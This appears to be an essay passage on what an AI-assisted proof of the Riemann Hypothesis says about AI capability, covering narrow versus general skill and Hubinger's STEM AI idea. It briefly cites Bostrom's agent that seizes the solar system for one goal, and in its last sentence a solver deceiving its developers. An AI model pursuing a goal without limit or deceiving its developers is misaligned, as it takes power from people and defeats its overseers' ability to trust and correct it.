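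The hypothesis has been a symbol in this field since at least 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* described an AI agent that converts the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove it. Nothing of the kind happened when the hypothesis was actually proved. Bostrom's agent is dangerous because it pursues one goal without limit, and that goal need not have been mathematical. A real proof shows that a system has the mathematical ability, but not whether it has goals like that.

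Naming a test in advance has some value because it stops people from explaining away every result afterward. The timing also surprised forecasters. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. People who underestimated AI this badly in mathematics may be underestimating it elsewhere.

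Understanding AI's article suggests that the alarming view could be completely wrong, because the kind of intelligence that solves the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, and wedding plans have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. AlphaProof is the extreme case, with mathematical skill that extends to nothing else.

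Claude is a much less clear case because it is a general-purpose model. Its mathematical success drew on broad knowledge and the ability to organise long work, and at least the second should be useful for many other things. But a proof isn't enough to establish its skill outside mathematics, which requires testing the same version on other kinds of work.

A solver with narrow abilities could still speed up AI development, even if it could not plan a wedding, because improving AI systems is largely a matter of mathematics and code. Understanding AI points out that the skill behind the Riemann proof seems similar to the skill needed to make AI models more capable. Hubinger saw a version of this problem in STEM AI. Such a system could give people powerful technology, including the means to build other AI, without helping to make that AI safe, because safety work requires thinking about people.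 Keeping a solver ignorant of itself would reduce the chance that it deceives its developers, but it would not limit how its owners use the mathematics.
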